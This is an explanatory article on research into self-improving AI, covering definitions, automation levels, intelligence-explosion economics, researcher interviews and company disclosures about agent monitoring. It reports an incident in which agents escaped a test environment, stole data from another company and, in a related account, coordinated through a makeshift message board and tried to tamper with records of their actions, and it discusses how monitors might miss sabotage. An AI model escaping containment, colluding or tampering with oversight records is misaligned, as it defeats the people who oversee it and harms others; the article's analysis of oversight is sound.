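# Public scrutiny of research on self-improving AI

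## What is recursive self-improvement research, and what does scrutinising it mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and develop more capable successors, which then do the same. In its full form, this needs no human involvement. No company has reached that point, but frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models of their time, already use their own models to help build the next ones. This practice falls under the broader term AI research automation, which means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, with any degree of human involvement. The work happens inside a handful of companies, which raises the question of how much of it other people can see, check and influence, and whether that is enough given what could be at stake. Some of the companies themselves now ask for rules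 on this.

### Origins and definitions

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, decades before the technology. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design machines better than itself. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People now use the phrase for hypothetical AI progress so fast that years of advances would happen in months or less. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects the phrase with current talk of RSI and treats both ideas as speculative. Good assumed a machine that already surpassed people at every intellectual activity, but the companies now working towards RSI need only a system good enough at AI research.

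Anthropic and OpenAI do not agree on what recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term strictly. In *When AI builds itself*, RSI means a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which the company has not built and does not regard as inevitable. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used the term more loosely. Its proposal for US federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reported early signs of RSI in existing systems and explained the term as AI development "itself accelerated by AI". By that definition, the process counts as RSI even if people pick every question and approve every result. OpenAI's chief scientist also leans toward the looser sense. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes machine intelligence that plays a larger and larger role in its own development, and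 he sees keeping people involved in that development as the main difficulty.

OpenAI does not use the term consistently, though. Three months after the proposal, its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today". Lehane added that agents able to do several days of a skilled researcher's work are evidence of where things are heading, but are not themselves RSI.

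Use of the term varies just as widely outside the companies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that a kind of RSI has gone on for years, since researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, an early press article from January 2026, applied the term to models that keep learning after their training ends. This is different, because a model can learn from experience without designing a successor.

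A law that took effect "once RSI begins" would already apply under OpenAI's wording of June 2026, but under Anthropic's it would apply to nobody until no humans remained in the loop. It is clearer to use "RSI" only for the loop in which systems build their own successors, and "AI research automation" for everything that leads up to it.

### One development cycle

Anthropic divides the work of making a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. If a team wants a model that makes fewer mistakes on long tasks, for example, deciding which experiments to run is research, and writing the code for them is engineering.

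Someone first has to choose a question, such as whether a fault lies in the training data, in the way training rewards the model, or somewhere else. People still do most of this. When OpenAI sorted the work of its researchers' agents by type for *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced.

The team then needs code to make the change and to test it. AI agents now write much of this code. These are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. The engineer states the aim and reviews the result. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase.

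Next the team tries the idea on a small scale. An agent can start a trial run, measure it, change the code and start again. Anthropic tests every new model on a small version of this loop. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks.

An idea that survives is used in training a full-size model. Agents watch these training runs for faults and help repair the infrastructure when it breaks. Both uses grew notably at OpenAI between January and August 2026. Pachocki explains that in one common method of training a model to behave well, an AI usually rates the model's actions against a written standard.

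The next step is to evaluate whether the new model makes fewer mistakes and whether it has picked up habits that its makers did not want. Agents can run the tests and analyse the output, but people mostly decide which results to trust. The last step is deciding whether to release the model, train a larger one or stop, and at OpenAI people make that decision. The process is recursive because the new model, once in use inside the company, can work on the next cycle.

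A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows one way to divide research between people and AI agents. People chose an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, thinks the work people still do in this research is essential for now. Yang gave two reasons to the *Der Spiegel* journalist Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*. First, current models cannot break a single instruction such as "develop a superintelligence" into sensible tasks, so people still decide which part of the code to improve. Second, the models evaluate their own output poorly, and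 a system that cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones may stall after one loop. Anthropic concedes that its models are much worse than people at choosing goals, but suspects that AI systems may in time acquire "research taste", as they have acquired other skills they once lacked.

### Levels of automation

Saying that a company "uses AI to build AI" conveys little, because AI takes part in some of these steps far more than in others. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, proposed a more detailed measure. Economists study automation using O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations by their tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is too vague for this purpose. One listed task, for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead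 lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier company, sorts them into six groups (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does.

Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026 for an index of its own research, with levels that run from AL0 to AL5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report that likens them to the grades for self-driving cars. Take one task, finding out why a training run keeps crashing, at each level:

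| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault unaided. |
| AL1 | Gives occasional, marginal help; the work itself does not change | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model summarises the logs and drafts a test script, and the engineer checks both. |
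| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The engineer names several suspects, an agent tests each one, and the engineer works out the cause. |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks why the jobs crash; an agent finds the cause and a fix, and the engineer approves it. |
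| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run on its own. |

Anthropic has described a real case that looks like AL4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix.

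The levels apply to tasks, so one company can be at AL4 in debugging and AL1 in strategy. Summary figures are therefore given as shares of work. In August 2026, Anthropic rated Claude as leading (AL4) on about 26% of its AI research and development, and at AL5 on none of it. The scale also helps show how definitions of RSI differ. Anthropic's strict definition would require something like AL5 across the whole cycle, including the choice of questions. Under OpenAI's June 2026 definition, AI only has to accelerate AI development, and AL2 would be enough for that.

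Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Its researchers also raise a deeper problem, which is that the list describes how people do research now. AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to sum up results. They might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a scale built on human tasks would not measure that progress.

### Internal deployment

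Much of this activity involves internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. A company's staff can work with a new model before anyone else. Anthropic's chart of code output per employee, for example, separately marks when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and when the model was released. Lehane reports that OpenAI's model Astra had to pass an evaluation of its alignment (roughly, whether it does what people intend) before wider use within the company.

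This matters for scrutiny because public release is the natural time for an outside check, and a model can do months of research before it is released, or without ever being released. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its proposal for federal law. It says that evaluations triggered only by deployment may not show governments enough of how capabilities develop, so it also wants periodic outside assessments that cover "highly capable internal deployments". The effects of in-house work can also reach beyond the company. In July 2026, as Schlak recounts, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a protected test environment, reached the internet and stolen data from another AI company. Several days passed before anyone discovered it.

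### Who is pursuing it

In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, and described these aims as the core of its research programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher planned for 2028 would set its own questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision, as Fortune (2026) explains. OpenAI chose the target, defined the term and measured the result itself. It also noted that its agents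 still need a good deal of human steering on complex tasks.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". In the same essay, he denies that greatly accelerating such research is the right collective choice, and the company has written that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Elon Musk has shown less hesitation, saying in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in the making of xAI's Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic hands a growing share of its development work to Claude, but its own timeline gives the date for closing the loop as "20XX?".

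Start-ups are also pursuing this research. One of them, Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include the computer scientists Jeff Clune and Richard Socher, wants to build an AI that poses its own research questions, answers them and learns from each round. It raised more than $650 million within a few months. Clune told Schlak that self-improving AI had about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five.

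Other researchers want to design AI systems that keep people involved in the research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), writing from Meta, argue for systems that do research together with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They consider this safer than autonomous self-improvement and easier to achieve. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has also spoken against building an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy.

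### The four parts of scrutiny

Scrutiny of this research covers four things: attention, disclosure, verification and the authority to intervene. Attention means that journalists, legislators and the public know about the research and discuss it. Disclosure means that a company gives outsiders information about the research, whether publicly or only to a regulator. Verification means that someone the company does not control checks that information against the company's models, data or practices. Authority to intervene means that someone outside the company has the power to make it change course, wait or stop.

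Recursive Superintelligence shows that a company can receive public attention without other kinds of scrutiny. Socher talked to Axios about the venture in January 2026, before its launch, but added, "I can't share too much". By July it had raised hundreds of millions and featured in a long article in *Der Spiegel*, and its founders were still guarded about their methods. Readers of both articles learn what the company hopes to build, but not how close it is or what precautions it takes. They have nothing to check and gain no power to halt the work.

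The other parts of scrutiny can also occur separately. OpenAI's announcement about its research intern was disclosure, but it relied on the company's own measurements. Evidence in this field is usually like this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the evidence in January 2026 as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". An outside body may also see material that the public never does. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the pace of Anthropic's progress in 2026, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, Salvaggio notes.

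A body that verifies developers' claims may not have the power to act on what it finds, either. OpenAI wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Under the plan, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

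## How much could depend on this research?

The case for scrutiny rests partly on where automating AI research could lead. AI systems might give research a one-time speedup of a few times, which would be a large but familiar kind of gain. Or each improvement in AI might speed up the next, so that progress kept accelerating and became an intelligence explosion. In economic models of research, a single ratio determines which outcome occurs, and nobody has measured it well yet.

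### The feedback condition

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a version of the argument that later work has built on. It considers AI systems that can do all AI research but run on a fixed stock of chips, so that only software can improve. Software here includes training methods, model designs, data and the tools around a model. Better software speeds up the research by letting the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more effort because researchers find the easy ones first.

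Forethought illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. The table compares a harder case, where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, with an easier case, where each takes one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, harder case | Months | Papers needed, easier case | Months |
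|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the harder case, progress fizzles out because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers. In the easier case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and any number of doublings would fit into eight months. The tipping point between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, since the workforce has then doubled too. Physical limits would stop a real system at some point, but nobody knows how far off they are.

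The general condition uses a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, it continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it slows down. This follows from a standard equation for research progress, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply to AI:

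dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra research effort brings, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A and dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

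Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an intelligence explosion need not follow even if AI does all the research, because r could still be below 1. Good had thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even with r below 1, progress might slow only gradually. Forethought works through a case where r is 0.7 and software's first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year.

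### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because human research has returns too. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. For image recognition, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for computer chess is 0.8. Researchers' computing power was growing during the years these figures cover, so Forethought lowered its best guess for a world with fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2.

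In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but only the uncertainty range for language models lies entirely above 1. They have limited confidence in both the data and the equation. Research on language models draws on work in other fields that a count of language papers misses. Economists designed the equation for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research many times over.

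Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those central values and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

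Many weak researchers may never equal one excellent researcher, however, and a model that adds up research effort leaves this out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore splits AI progress in two. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli puts the returns at 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), both with wide margins.

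An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure is not a real-world forecast, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. The simulations are more useful for identifying the source of the uncertainty. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the loop already sustains itself. They roughly calculated that it would if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and is growing. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule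 out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### Amdahl's law

As long as people do part of the research, their part limits the pace of the whole. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

If a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 hours of that work ten times faster, that work takes 8 hours and the other 20 hours are unchanged. The project then takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if AI cut the 80 hours to nothing, the remaining 20 would limit the speedup to a factor of 5.

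The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's figure of 26% of research work led by Claude. If that share reflects working time, doing all of it instantly would make the research as a whole only 1.35 times faster. Any larger gain has to come from AI's partial help with the other 74%. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, when human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it.

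But the cap rises as AI takes over more tasks, from 5 when AI does 80% of the work to 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Tadepalli's capability condition in effect requires the cap to rise fast enough, so in that model an explosion can happen even if AI never takes over the last task.

### Computing power and research judgement

Automated research might have plenty of labour but too few chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments a model processes) a day. In one test of AI research skills, a model used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. This assumes expert-level systems that cost no more to run than today's. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter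 essay, makes a more cautious forecast of effective workforces in the hundreds of thousands at each leading company.

These workers would still have to test their ideas, and experiments also use computing power. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the r > 1 threshold by assuming that thinking alone drives progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, drop that assumption and ask how easily research labour can replace computing power. An explosion remains possible if the two are good substitutes; otherwise, the supply of computing power limits research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Ho and Whitfill worked out an intermediate case in which computing power accounts for about two thirds of the effect of research spending. This divides all their estimates of r by three, which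 puts them all below 1.

AI researchers could get round this by extrapolating from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some ideas only prove useful at full scale, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training and the rest to build a larger model, so Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

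Research judgement is harder to express in an equation. Anthropic tested it on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the outcome of the session, then compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

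Salvaggio doubts that progress of this kind leads to self-improvement. He argued in November 2026 that much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from a training method that rewards models for answers a computer can check. METR used benchmarks of the same sort of task to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Skill at these tasks may not carry over to choosing a research question, which a computer can't check. Salvaggio also expects a closed loop to degrade, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The agents in such a loop are copies of one model, so their ideas converge.

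He supports this with an experiment from summer 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did poorly at the research. They ignored feedback and carried on with approaches that had plainly failed.

The critique applies most to RSI in the strict sense, where no person is left to redirect the work, and less to research in which people choose the questions and AI does nearly everything else. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that such work would compound even if Claude never acquired good taste. The experiment also covers only agents from one summer, and the models' judgement improved measurably in Anthropic's test within five months.

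### Harms and benefits

One commonly named harm is that misaligned systems could shape their successors. A flaw in the AI that rates a model during training could pass to that model, which might later rate the next one. Anthropic fears that the rare faults of today's models could compound in this way, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lost control. People who take less part in the research would also lose the practice they need to notice such faults. The July 2026 escape at OpenAI was a small example of how oversight can fail. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues write that, at the extreme, a loss of control could end in human extinction.

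Self-improving AI could also concentrate power in whichever government or company leads its development. Courts, elections and rival states restrain a government or company only while it can't vastly outthink everyone else. A state might use the AI to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals that expected this might strike first. Later, a leader who had automated the work of officials and soldiers would need fewer people's consent to seize power.

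The third worry is speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses the possibility of a century of change in a decade, which courts and legislatures would have to keep up with. Some defences are also slower than the threats they counter. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

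Faster AI research would not automatically lead to any of this. Systems might far surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before they did so in general, which would leave time to respond. Laboratory experiments and supply chains would still take time. Competitors might also catch up quickly enough to restrain any leader.

The possible benefits are large as well. Medical cures and new technologies could arrive years or decades earlier, saving people who would have died in the meantime. Anthropic expects that systems able to automate AI research would probably have skills that carry over to other sciences. They could also speed up research on AI safety. Clark hopes to use them on problems where progress is very hard, such as cancer, but he sees an obstacle in the "very, very narrow pipes" through which institutions now pass new drug candidates. Anthropic similarly argues that learning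 what a drug does over decades of use would take decades, however intelligent the system. So the benefits might come more slowly than the advances in AI itself. Most of the benefit would be in getting things sooner, whereas a loss of control could be permanent.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about these possibilities with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

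Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would amplify other dangers, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said that academics had not seen the progress up close, and sceptics said that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate.

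Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve the systems with the strongest coding and research abilities for internal use. The share is lower in the study's more detailed breakdown. Of the 20 people who clearly answered the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on circumstances. The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would also help competitors. In ten interviews, interviewees mentioned companies' need for revenue and investment as a reason for release.

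The researchers were divided over red lines, defined in the study as limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. A precise limit, such as a test score, may fail to capture the danger it is meant to mark, while a vague one is hard to enforce. A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all interviewees favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far research automation has gone.

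The sample was small and not random. Fewer than one in seven invitees took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. People who worry about the subject may have been more willing to discuss it. The counts therefore show which views exist among informed researchers, but not how common they are in the field.

In 2026, Anthropic co-founder Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. This is one person's opinion, and Axios noted that such statements also serve Anthropic's image as the responsible company.

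### Should scrutiny match the stakes?

The usual argument for close scrutiny rests on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing a million lives counts as much as the certain loss of 10,000. On this reasoning, society should watch AI research closely even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, because the possible loss is so great.

One objection is that this reasoning would justify scrutiny of any danger someone can imagine, because even a tiny probability of a large enough loss yields an enormous expected loss. The probabilities may also come from people who benefit from the attention, as Axios observed of Anthropic.

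The best reply is that progress in research automation can be observed, and it has been fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before that. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude led rose from 1% to 26%. Neither trend proves that r is above 1 or that harm would follow, but they make the probability more than a guess, and slower trends would have lowered it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), published before most of this evidence existed, took a similar position. It called the data on research returns inconclusive but judged runaway growth plausible enough to prepare for.

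An expected-value argument also has to count the drawbacks of scrutiny, which vary greatly with its form. A power to halt research could delay cures, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government might abuse it to slow every company except a favoured one. Reporting and outside checks have much smaller drawbacks, and they would help to establish how large the danger is. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, and the companies hold much of the data needed to measure that rate. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely can therefore still support reporting and outside checks, but the case for a power to halt research requires stronger evidence that the danger is real.

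## What do AI companies disclose about automating their own research?

The companies that automate AI research hold most of the data on how fast that automation is progressing, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published some of it. Anthropic has released the most numbers. OpenAI has reported how heavily its researchers use AI agents, and Google DeepMind has judged that research as a whole has not sped up significantly. Each company chose what to measure and did the measuring itself.

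### Anthropic's essay of June 2026

*When AI builds itself* combined public benchmarks with previously unreleased data from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also cited figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's code.

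Anthropic also reported that its engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, but it used two different baselines. The introduction uses 2021 to 2025, and a later passage uses 2024 alone. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so the increase cannot be exactly eightfold against both. Lines of code are also a poor measure of productivity. If an agent writes 300 lines where a careful engineer would have written 50, the count rises sixfold with no benefit to the company. Anthropic acknowledges that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

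In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

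Even an accurate figure for staff output would not measure the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress by raising staff output would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. A fourfold gain would therefore nearly double the pace of progress on Redwood's estimate, but fall far short of doing so on Anthropic's.

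Some of the essay's evidence comes from tasks with a fixed score. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

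The April 2026 project on weak supervisors also used a score, which ran from 0% for the weak supervisor's performance alone to 100% for that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while Claude's agents reached 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

Other results depend on grading by Claude itself. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, and another graded the test of research judgement.

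The test is also limited because the best model's 64% win rate comes from moments when the researcher had taken a detour, which made the researcher's choice unusually easy to beat. The company acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison and uses the result mainly to compare successive models. To check whether the judge was biased, the company added the 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about a fifth of those. A judge that simply preferred Claude's proposals would have favoured them in both sets.

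### Anthropic's measurements of September 2026

In September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic published figures on how it builds its models. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic wants to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). It will publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026).

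The 26% figure for work that Claude leads comes from the first measure. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then studied how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model rated each on the scale from AL0 to AL5.

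In February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of the work. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, where AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. AL3 is one level below "AI leads", so a slightly more lenient judge could raise the 26% a good deal without any change in the work.

In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the measurements, Park (2026) writes that an outside check of the automation index would need a method shared by several companies, and a third party or another company's model to test the Claude judge.

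Anthropic examined its use of computing power over a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and 12% of the computing power used for the part of that work led by AI. The company notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the 6% figure does not measure the company's whole safety effort.

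The definition of safety research also matters, because a project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work or as product improvement. Park notes that outsiders would need Anthropic's category definitions and a chance to rerun its classifier on a random sample. Wheatley reports that Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify, and therefore thinks it could be important in any future effort to slow development.

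Anthropic has also published a risk report, dated August 2026, with a section on automated research. The public version is redacted, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version. In December, the company published a chart of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the chart in response to a similar one from OpenAI.

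### How much of the agents' work people read

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Two automated systems monitor the company's agents, and one of them checks actions before they happen and can block them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

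The second system examines work that agents have already finished. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did, for a closer look. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. IT之家 adds that the company flags between one and two in every thousand pieces of agent activity for further review. If this rate applies to transcripts, it gives the weekly total:

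100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts

People read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and one in every one to two million of all transcripts. If each transcript takes ten minutes, the week's reading would take one person about a working day. Reading even one in a thousand of 50 million transcripts would take more than 200 full-time staff.

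The weekly total is an inference and may be too high, because "activity" could mean single actions instead of whole transcripts. A billion decisions in August is about 225 million a week, which would be only two to five per transcript, very few for agents that can work for hours. But even with a tenth as many transcripts, people would still read no more than one in 100,000.

Oversight can be strong even if the share is low. Nobody could read everything 30,000 agents do, and a good filter would pass the worst cases to the reviewers. The protection depends on how much the filter misses. Anthropic reports that its monitors cover 100% of agents' actions, but a monitor could look at every action and still miss half of all sabotage. Park lists two things that would help outsiders judge the monitors: how often they catch known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to get past them.

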